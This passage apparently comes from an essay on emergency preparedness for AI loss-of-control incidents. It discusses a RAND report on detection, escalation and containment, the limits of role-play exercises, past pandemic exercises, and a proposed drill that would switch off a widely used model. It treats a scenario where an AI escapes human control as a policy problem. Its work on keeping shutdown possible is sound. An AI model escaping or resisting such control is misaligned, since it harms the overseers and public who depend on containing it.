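Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman, Henry Wu and colleagues, covers what should happen before and during such an emergency. It treats detection, escalation and containment as connected tasks. Someone has to recognise the warning signs, pass them to people with the authority to act, and have a plan for limiting the damage. A 15-day reporting deadline would delay escalation the most.

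Role-play is good at exposing gaps of this kind. If none of the players knows who can order a data centre to close, the exercise has been useful, even if its story is artificial. It is much weaker evidence of whether officials would be willing to order a shutdown, because the players don't risk losing an election or have to answer to investors or a hospital whose systems have gone down. The designers also choose what the players learn and when, so a scenario that eventually reveals that an AI is responsible removes a doubt that officials might never resolve in a real crisis.

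Exercises can also reveal gaps that then go unfixed. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion over which agency was in charge, and COVID-19 exposed much the same confusion within months. Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016 also simulated an influenza pandemic and showed that the country was unready, but it did not rehearse a national lockdown, the measure the government eventually used against COVID-19.

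Officials would learn more from a live drill. When the American military grounded civilian aircraft for its air defence exercises in the early 1960s, passengers missed flights, and airlines learned what a halt of up to twelve hours involved. An AI equivalent would be to switch off a widely used model for an afternoon, with weeks of notice, and record which hospitals, banks and offices could carry on. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June came closest, though nobody planned it as a drill. Customers could use other companies' models while they waited, so it is a poor guide to how they would manage if every company's models were switched off at once.
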